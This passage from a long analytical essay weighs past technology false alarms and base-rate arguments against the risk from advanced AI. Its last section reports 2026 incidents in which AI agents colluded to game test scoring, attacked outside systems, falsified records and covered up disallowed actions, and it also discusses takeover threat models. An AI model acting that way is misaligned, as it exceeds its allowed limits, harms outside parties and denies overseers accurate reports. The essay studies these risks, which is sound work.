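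The two successes also required only small, brief sacrifices. Physicists who withheld papers in 1940 gave up credit for a few years, but no income. The DNA makers are a more useful test because they had something to sell. Four companies controlled 80% of the market, which made agreement easier, and their large drug-company customers pressed them to screen orders. Commercial interest favoured restraint here too. The American government later issued its own guidance, which was weaker than either of the industry's own standards.

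Six cases, four of them from biology, are too few to show how often self-governance works. They are better evidence of the conditions it needs.

### How early people acted

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) asked whether anyone had prepared for a new and severe threat at least ten years ahead, without wide support from scientists or the chance to learn from mistakes. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of ten on seven criteria. How early people acted counted for nearly half the total, and the lack of feedback for nearly a quarter.

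Szilard scored highest, at 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes came next, at 7.11. The Non-Proliferation Treaty scored 6.14, Y2K repairs 5.76 and Asilomar 5.70. These scores measure how early and how blindly people acted, not whether they succeeded. Fleming's warning was one of the earliest, yet resistant infections now kill many people.

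The ranking is uncertain, because for more than half the leads the researcher's upper estimate was above Szilard's score. A firmer finding is that hardly anyone had to work without feedback. On a scale where ten meant having to get everything right the first time, the average was 3.8 and no lead scored above seven. Even officials preparing New Orleans for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. The successes among the eight cases fit this pattern. Programmers set clocks forward to see what broke, and the members of the ozone treaty tightened it repeatedly as measurements came in.

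### How often alarms are false

Hansen and Tickner sorted 88 alleged false alarms into six groups. Only four of the 88 met their strict definition of a false alarm.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence shows both a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or the exposure is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
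| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk may increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted on a risk that did not exist | 4 | Saccharin |

The thinning of the ozone layer is one of the eight cases because some writers had dismissed it as a scare. The table also includes the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but the case does not count as a false positive, since health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout and there was no mistaken regulation.

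Cox gave examples of unproven risks that the reviewers had counted as real. In one, they treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared harm from dioxin was real. In others, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as proof of cause. The list offers some support for this complaint, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in ordinary amounts. Hansen and Tickner themselves accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

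The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the cases are categorized. The reviewers found four false alarms among 88 cases, or about 5%. Counting only the cases they settled leaves four false alarms and 28 real risks, or one false alarm in eight. If all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated alarms also proved false, the share would be 47 out of 88, or 53%. That is too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. But some of the undecided cases look increasingly like false alarms. In 2024, for example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones were not linked to brain cancer.

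These figures don't measure how often warnings in general are false alarms. Every case was listed because a critic had already called it a false alarm, which should make false alarms unusually common on the list. The requirement that a regulator had acted should make them less common, since officials tend to ignore the flimsiest warnings. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which first published the result, concluded that fear of false positives was no reasonable argument against precaution. Its data support a narrower conclusion, that critics of regulation often call a risk imaginary when it is real or undecided.

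A fairer sample would consist of warnings that somebody picked before knowing how they turned out. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a book review in *Resources*, describes one that comes close. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had selected because they were controversial, and judged a generation later whether the warnings had been true. Warnings from scientists working in the normal way at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. This is a reason to give weight to who is warning, though the biologists who feared recombinant DNA were also orthodox scientists.

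A false alarm can also be reasonable. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people, and new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine, and it gave roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was a mistake given what scientists knew, and they found that more research would not have prevented any of the four false positives. One official adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have avoided most of the harm.

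### Warnings that people ignored

A list of catastrophes that did not happen leaves out the warnings that came true. British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, nobody systematically monitored the health of asbestos workers over the following decades, although methods for doing so existed. Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999, but people are still dying from it because the disease it causes can take 40 years to appear. Animal tests in 1937 gave early signs that polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals used in electrical equipment, were toxic, but companies kept making them for decades.

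Leaded petrol followed a similar course. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health scientists warned the next year that exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, after the geochemist Clair Patterson and others had shown how far the lead had spread. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

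Officials were sometimes reassured by a lack of evidence when nobody had looked for any. British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The government at first relied on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but researchers only began to test this in 1989, and they eventually found that cows could pass it on. The European Environment Agency describes the government's reassurances as a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

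These cases strengthen the suspicion that restraint is easier when it means giving up little. Asbestos and leaded petrol were profitable and useful, and their harm was slow and hard to trace. About 70 years passed between the first public warnings about leaded petrol and the American ban on selling it for road vehicles. The delay was a century for asbestos in Britain, while CFCs took 13 years from the first warning to the treaty.

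Cheap alternatives explain only part of the difference, since oil companies could have made smoother-burning petrol in other ways. The ozone hole was also a sudden, visible and alarming event, while lead did its damage without one. When a harm grows slowly, people have time to change course, but the ignored warnings show that they may not use it.

Neither the eight cases nor the list of asbestos, PCBs and lead shows how often credible warnings come true, because the cases in both were selected by outcome. The eight cases alone would suggest that little harm usually follows a credible warning, and the other three alone would suggest that serious harm usually does.

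### A rate from a record without extinctions

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff set the causes aside and counted threatening inventions to estimate how likely one is to wipe out humanity, given that none has done so yet. The result was a starting point for estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of people.

The method treats every such invention as having the same unknown chance of causing extinction. It starts with a prior, a spread of beliefs about that chance before looking at the record. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior behaves as if someone had already seen *a* extinctions and *b* survivals. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the average estimate becomes *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*). Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice for someone with little to go on, which gives:

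0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The estimated risk depends on which inventions count. One approach included each invention on a historical list for which it was possible to tell a story of near-extinction. This gave 0.61%, which implies about 81 inventions. Grouping similar ones together gave 5%, which implies nine. A third approach took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks and applied it to the past. This gave 6.33%, which implies about seven.

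The choice of prior matters even more, as a few alternatives show.

| Prior | Estimate before looking at the record | After 7 inventions | After 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| Beta(1, 1), every chance equally likely | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(5, 5), a firmer belief in a high risk | 50% | 29% | 5.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99), a belief that the risk is low | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

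The final column runs from about one in 8,000 to about one in 18, although every row uses the same 81 survivals. The record alone can rule out only high risks. If each invention had carried a 5.5% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving 81 of them. With seven inventions, the risk per invention would have to be nearly 50% for the chance of survival to be that low.

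Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results as an upper bound because they leave out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that people have already survived. That is reasonable for a typical invention, but less so for one much more powerful than those before it. Long survival before modern technology is also little evidence that modern technology is safe.

The assumption that all inventions carry the same risk also conflicts with the eight cases. A bomb had no chance of igniting the air, but nuclear war was possible, so an average of the two risks does not describe either one accurately. The count also includes each invention as a completed test, but nuclear weapons still exist and could still cause a catastrophe.

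### What survivors cannot see

The record also could not include a human extinction, because nobody would have been left to write it down. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this biases estimates of extinction risk, an effect they called the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the collider bounds dealt with the same problem.

Imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life, half of which suffer a certain kind of disaster. The disaster kills everyone on nine out of ten of the planets it strikes. Afterwards there are observers on 50 of the stricken planets and on all 500 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9%, find the disaster in their past, although it struck half the planets. If *P* is the true chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance that it kills all observers, the share of survivors who find it in their past is:

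*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*)

As *Q* approaches one, this share falls to zero unless the disaster was certain to strike. On this view, survivors would see a clean record whether their planet was safe or dangerous, so the record is no evidence about the kinds of disaster that leave no survivors. Freitas-Groff's estimate would then stay at its prior of 50%, however many inventions people had survived.

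Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but still has excellent reason to suspect they meant to miss. Similarly, humanity was more likely to survive 81 inventions if they were fairly safe. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore needs no special correction.

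The dispute depends on whether people should take their own existence as given or count it as evidence. The firing squad example makes the second view more convincing, at least for inventions, because humanity already existed before each of them and might not have survived. That view is harder to apply to ancient disasters that would have prevented humans from evolving, since nobody was there yet to survive them. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

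Smaller catastrophes largely avoid the problem, because they leave plenty of people to record them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years, a rate of about 2% a year. The rate for events that killed at least 10% is about 0.2% a year. All of these events were wars, famines or epidemics. The essay finds that none of the many technologies introduced over those centuries directly caused a catastrophe of this size, though it counts wars fought with new weapons as wars rather than technological catastrophes.

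In these data, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. Extending that pattern to the death of everyone would give one extinction every 5,000 years. Since humans have lasted about 300,000 years, the pattern very probably breaks down for the largest events. But this argument uses human survival as evidence, so it would not persuade someone who accepts the anthropic shadow.

Freitas-Groff's calculation can also be applied to the smaller catastrophes, where it does not depend on the dispute. If none of 81 threatening inventions has directly killed even 1% of humanity, the same prior gives a 0.61% chance that the next one will do so and leave survivors. This is also reassuring about extinction if technologies that can kill everyone usually cause smaller disasters first. Nuclear weapons and engineered germs could plausibly follow that pattern, but vacuum decay would either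 destroy everything or never happen, so a long history without small disasters is not reassuring about it.

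## Whether the record applies to advanced AI

By April 2023, ten thousand people had signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about two decades, went further, writing in *Time* that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The fear is that such a system would pursue goals its makers had not intended, and that nobody could stop it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied to both in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), largely by appealing to history.

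Forecasters call this approach the outside view. They start with what usually happened in similar cases and give less weight to the details of the new one. The method has a good record in other fields. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who judged it much more likely to give realistic estimates. He also cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it.

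### Hanson's argument from history

Hanson argues that innovation nearly always comes in small steps, even when it is fast. As evidence, he said in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the most cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of its citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI develops in the same way, many organisations will sell systems of similar ability, and customers, competitors and courts will punish those whose systems misbehave. Hanson expects the worst failures to resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which rarely threaten the rest of the world.

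He is most sceptical of a scenario known as "foom", in which an AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and works for almost every task. The AI also becomes an agent with goals of its own, those goals change radically, and its owners fail to notice. *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) puts the probability at "much less than one percent" because the scenario combines so many things that have been rare.

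That number depends on whether the assumptions are independent. If five independent assumptions each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. But a commenter on a repost of the essay pointed out that sudden progress and broad ability probably go together. If the first assumption has a 30% chance and each of the others has a 70% chance once the earlier ones hold, the total is 0.3 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 7%.

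Hanson says that very sudden progress, broad usefulness, and long secrecy within one project are each rare in a technology. The atomic bomb had the sudden progress and some of the secrecy. It was more than a thousand times as powerful as any earlier bomb, and the Manhattan Project hid it from the public for years, though not from Soviet spies. One exception does not refute the claim that these features are rare, but the bomb also came closer to causing a global catastrophe than any other technology in the record.

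Hanson has also used the outside view to forecast AI. In 2019 he saw little difference between the current boom and earlier ones, which had also produced impressive demonstrations, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He compared preparing for it so early to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war. Four years later he wrote that the best systems seemed to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and progress since then has made a century look far too long. This weakens his case for waiting, which assumed that there was plenty of time, though one poor forecast does not discredit the outside view.

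The figure of less than 1% also covers only foom. Hanson takes some other dangers more seriously, including a sudden shift to an AI-run economy in which most people lose their wages and might starve without enough charity or insurance.

*Contra Hanson on AI risk* rejects historical trends as a guide to something unprecedented and reasons from computer science instead. It argues that fairly simple programs could achieve almost any outcome by planning, and questions whether the first such program must be far off. The history of nanotechnology suggests that a machine can be possible without being near. Bacteria prove that self-replicating molecular machines are possible, but engineers are still far from building one. AI has advanced much faster than nanotechnology, though, so the comparison is not very comforting.

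### How this alarm differs from earlier ones

A simpler version of the outside view holds that people always panic about new technology and are nearly always wrong. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson argues that people have always feared change and would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay from the other side, suggests that people accept reassurance about AI mainly because they want it to be true. Both may be right about people's motives, but those motives don't show how dangerous AI is.

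Nobody seems to have counted the failed alarms properly. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* describes asking several people in AI safety for a list of past predictions of technological doom and finding none. Sceptics tend to cite scares about technologies such as bicycles and electricity. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed in Canada's parliament that many people who had warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but said that some were right, as with nuclear weapons. The eight cases examined here also include alarms that people heeded, and counting those as failures would make the record look more reassuring than it is.

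Only three of the eight cases (the burning atmosphere, the colliders and gray goo) clearly involved predictions of human extinction, though some people feared that nuclear war would also kill everyone. Three cases are far too few to establish a base rate for such predictions.

Some people who build AI share the fear, and many writers think this makes it more credible than most such alarms. The record supports that argument only modestly. Teller and Berg both worried about their own work, and both fears proved false. But scientists could check those fears by calculation or experiment, while AI developers have no equivalent way to settle whether a system much more capable than people would be safe.

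The most important difference is that advanced AI might pursue goals and resist correction. Programmers in 1999 did not have to worry that a payroll system would work properly during a test and then deliberately do something else. The two cases that did involve opponents were nuclear war and bioterrorism, and there the opponents were people, whose limits helped keep everyone else safe. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at bioterrorism failed because its members lacked skill, a weakness that a highly capable AI would not have.

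Hanson replies that people also deceive one another, and that organisations cope by monitoring people and testing them in unusual situations. He adds that fear of punishment, more than kindness, keeps most people from breaking the law. He also says that economists who study disloyal managers and employees have not found that smarter ones cause worse problems. This argument is reasonable for AI systems roughly as capable as people, but much weaker for far more capable systems, because the economists studied only humans and a threat of punishment works only if somebody is strong enough to carry it out.

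### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but they object to treating it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. According to Aalborg University's summary for its students, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

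*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan published by the World Bank, separates the invention of a method from its widespread use, with software as an example. Researchers invent language models, and companies turn them into products such as code editors. Some people then start making simple apps with these products, and eventually everyone might have custom software. Each step takes time, and a model's high score does not show that a product based on it will be useful. Similarly, factory owners took roughly 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

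Rapid progress in the models is therefore not enough to refute the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor did not count a disappointing model as support for it either. In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 and some people felt let down. The guide describes the dispute as a clash between two worldviews, each of which can seem almost true by definition to those who hold it.

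Slow adoption is a good reason to expect work and productivity to change slowly, but it is less useful for predicting catastrophes that do not require wide adoption. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on a city three weeks after the first test, long before nuclear technology had spread through the economy. Similarly, one AI system inside one company might do great harm before most firms have learned to use anything like it.

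Institutions do not always use the time that slow change gives them, as the long delays over asbestos and leaded petrol showed. Slow change helps only if somebody looks for the damage and has the power to act on it.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a broader claim for continuity. It lists seven great disruptions, from writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed each one into new norms and institutions. But the list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and germs that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. Over the next century and a half, most of the people of the Americas died, many from new diseases. Survivors and newcomers built new institutions, but a disruption can be "absorbed" in this sense and still be a catastrophe for the people living through it.

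Makrehchi does not claim that history makes AI safe. He expects its ordinary effects to be governable and its extreme risks to be possibly unlike anything before. He also proposes five signs that AI is breaking with the historical pattern:

- simple trends stop predicting how well new systems perform;
- AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and other oversight can reduce it;
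- computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress;
- schools, laws and labour markets have only months to adapt, where they once had years.

These signs are more useful than the general question of whether AI is "normal", because people can check them. But by the time harm is visibly growing faster than oversight, it may be too late to slow the harm.

### How much the choice of comparison matters

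Freitas-Groff compared AI with several groups of past events, including the threatening inventions he counted. The table gives his estimates of the chance of human extinction over 50 years. For products, it gives the share that had a serious defect, a much looser stand-in for extinction.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
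| AI systems to date | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| The arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of comparison, and someone who reports a single figure from history has usually made that choice already.

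His estimates of how much AI might control are higher, ranging from 5% to 60% of the resources now available to people. This is partly because he includes governments and companies as a reference class. Governments and companies are more capable than any individual and control around a fifth of resources on his measures. On these figures, AI is much more likely to take over a large share of human affairs than to kill everyone. Such a takeover might be harmless if people still decided what the AI did.

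The comparison with a more capable species produces the most worrying numbers, and Freitas-Groff gives it the most weight. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans are cleverer. If machines became cleverer than people, our fate might depend on them in the same way.

About half of the world's species of very large animals died out after humans reached their habitats. The estimated rate at which intelligent species cause such extinctions depends on which animals count as intelligent enough. Counting only humans gives 50%. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so counting all eight gives 50% ÷ 8, or about 6%. Counting all 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%.

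The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the related objection that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Greater intelligence is evidently not enough for one species to dominate another. Humans also had language and could pass on what they learned, and AI systems have both advantages.

People design AI and can test and retrain it, at least for now, whereas mammoths could do none of this with humans. That is a good reason to think the extinction figures may be too high. Freitas-Groff also says they may be too low, because an AI might keep improving itself. The comparison works best as a reply to the claim that history contains nothing alarming. It depends too heavily on which animals are chosen to give a probability.

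### Whether any comparison is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of estimate. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that human extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. They think extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroids are different, they say, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to calculate how often a huge one should occur, while nobody has an equivalent theory of AI.

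Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%.

Those records do not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never forecasts below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster can greatly overstate rare risks without anybody noticing. A forecaster could also greatly understate the risk of extinction without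 being found out, because nobody would survive to score the forecast.

Freitas-Groff accepts that the two sides can simply trade rival comparisons, which critics call "reference-class tennis". He replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that it is worth knowing which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a fair defence of his exercise as a way to understand the disagreement, but it does not narrow the range.

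If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that advanced AI has no suitable reference class, history cannot show that the risk is 10% or that it is one in a million. Their objection therefore also applies to the argument that AI is probably safe because earlier technologies were, since that argument uses those technologies as a reference class.

This problem only partly applies to their own prediction of slow adoption, because the histories of many earlier technologies are reasonable evidence of how the next one will spread through the economy. They also make the political argument that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That argument concerns who has the burden of proof and doesn't address the size of the risk. People who do not want to be exposed to the risk could make a similar complaint about the companies that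 create it.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also argue that using the past to dismiss the risk from AI is on "shaky ground". But they treat most of the sceptics' arguments as errors and scrutinise the arguments for alarm less closely. Doubts about whether history is a useful guide to AI should make both sides less confident.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is luck, since people cannot uninvent a technology.

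Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that technology will eventually reach a point at which devastation is very likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing individuals and governments from doing harm. Its main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones require uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce, but physicists in the 1930s could not have known beforehand that the bomb would be difficult to make. If anyone could have made one at home from common materials, some people would have used them, and cities might not have survived.

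A long record without catastrophe is good evidence that catastrophic technologies are rare among the kinds already developed. It is much weaker evidence about a new kind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will behave like earlier technologies, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 5%. A record twice as long and just as clean might halve the 0.1%, but the total would still be about 5%. Only evidence about how similar AI is to those technologies, or about AI itself, could change it much.

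This argument limits what we can infer from history, but it is not evidence that AI is a black ball. Every invention is new in some way, and someone could have made the same argument about lasers. The 10% in the example therefore needs some other justification.

The urn is also a misleading picture of how technology becomes safe or dangerous. A ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it, but the danger from CFCs depended on how governments responded after chemists discovered it. Bostrom's hypothesis allows for this because the outcome depends on how well the world can control a technology, but the simple story about luck leaves it out.

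### What the nuclear comparison can support

Writers on AI policy use nuclear weapons more than any of the other seven cases. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. Hatz defends the comparison against the common criticism that the two technologies are too different to compare, arguing that it can be useful without being close because it gives people concepts such as deterrence, examples of what failed, and a reason to take ambitious proposals seriously.

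One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed works concludes that an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would meet the same objection. It also argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The leading AI powers have no comparable understanding.

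Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most works on the idea also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because it is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear work from early on. The bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of AI.

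Some researchers want to control advanced computer chips, as governments control nuclear material. Chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones, so the idea has some promise. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once a company has released a trained model, controlling chips does not remove existing copies.

Hatz also counts the differences between the nuclear case and AI as useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but it lets almost any finding count in favour of making the comparison. The nuclear case is a good source of ideas to test, but weak evidence that a particular policy would succeed. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed make the same point, noting that it is a single case and that nobody can rerun history to test what caused the outcome. The works Hatz reviewed are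 also mostly about how to govern AI, so they don't support either a high or a low estimate of the chance of disaster.

Nuclear restraint worked as well as it did partly because fissile material was scarce and the United States protected its allies. A treaty on AI would not automatically come with an equivalent of either.

Most of the predicted catastrophes failed to happen for identifiable reasons, such as the rate at which hot air loses heat or the price of flying Concorde. Those reasons did not protect people from technology in general, so the record is reassuring about advanced AI only to the extent that the same causes, or equally effective ones, also apply to AI.

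## Which past causes of safety act on AI in 2026

Until recently, the fear that people might lose control of advanced AI was based mostly on arguments and laboratory tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Nobody intended these break-ins, so they help show whether the fear rests on a false premise.

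### Whether the premise is false

The largest incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

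Much in this investigation supports the pessimists. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, yet one sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

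The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is very different from seeking power over people. One agent classified the attack as malicious and refused to join, and the activity declined as many of the agents' runs ended. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. The team's remit did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

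In September, Anthropic assessed four of its own incidents. In each test, it had told the model there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, but it now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

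In the four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic reports that its first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. That low count is reassuring only if many of the runs offered a similar opportunity to do harm, and most of them probably did not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case outside these four, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute test after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have sometimes tried to cover up disallowed actions.

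The premise is therefore at least partly true, since today's training methods do produce systems that ignore limits to finish a task. The incidents do not show that an AI would keep goals of its own for months, or defeat people determined to stop it. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* says an earlier METR report found that agents could secretly start limited operations of their own, but that these failed under thorough investigation. Tests made the original fear about recombinant DNA look less plausible, whereas tests of AI have made the milder part of the fear about AI look more plausible and have left the extreme part unresolved.

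### Technical barriers

Nobody could build gray goo, and Aum Shinrikyo could not make an effective biological weapon. A similar obstacle is harder to find in AI, where progress is speeding up. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to a METR assessment reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

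The best hope for a technical barrier is that AI research needs scarce computing power as well as ideas. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more chips to test the extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a simple formula in which progress is proportional to:

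(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI multiplied a company's research labour by ten and the company got no new chips, progress would be 10<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 3.5, times as fast. The shortage of chips would reduce the speedup considerably but not prevent it.

That calculation leaves out the feedback from better AI doing better research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate whether this feedback would keep progress accelerating. It divides the growth rate of algorithms' efficiency by the growth rate of the effort to improve them. If the result is above one, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Below one, progress fizzles out.

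One objection is that some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so past gains from algorithms may look large only because companies were also buying more chips. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the effect is small, since companies probably compare each new model with one only a few months older. In an invented example, correcting for the extra chips reduces a year's gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. Companies have not published the figures needed to settle this, so people outside the companies can't rely on this barrier, though it may exist.

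Leading models also need less computing power than outsiders thought. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Other developers can also catch up quickly. Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If only the leading companies can build a dangerous model today, that limit protects people only for the months it takes others to catch up.

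### Commercial failure

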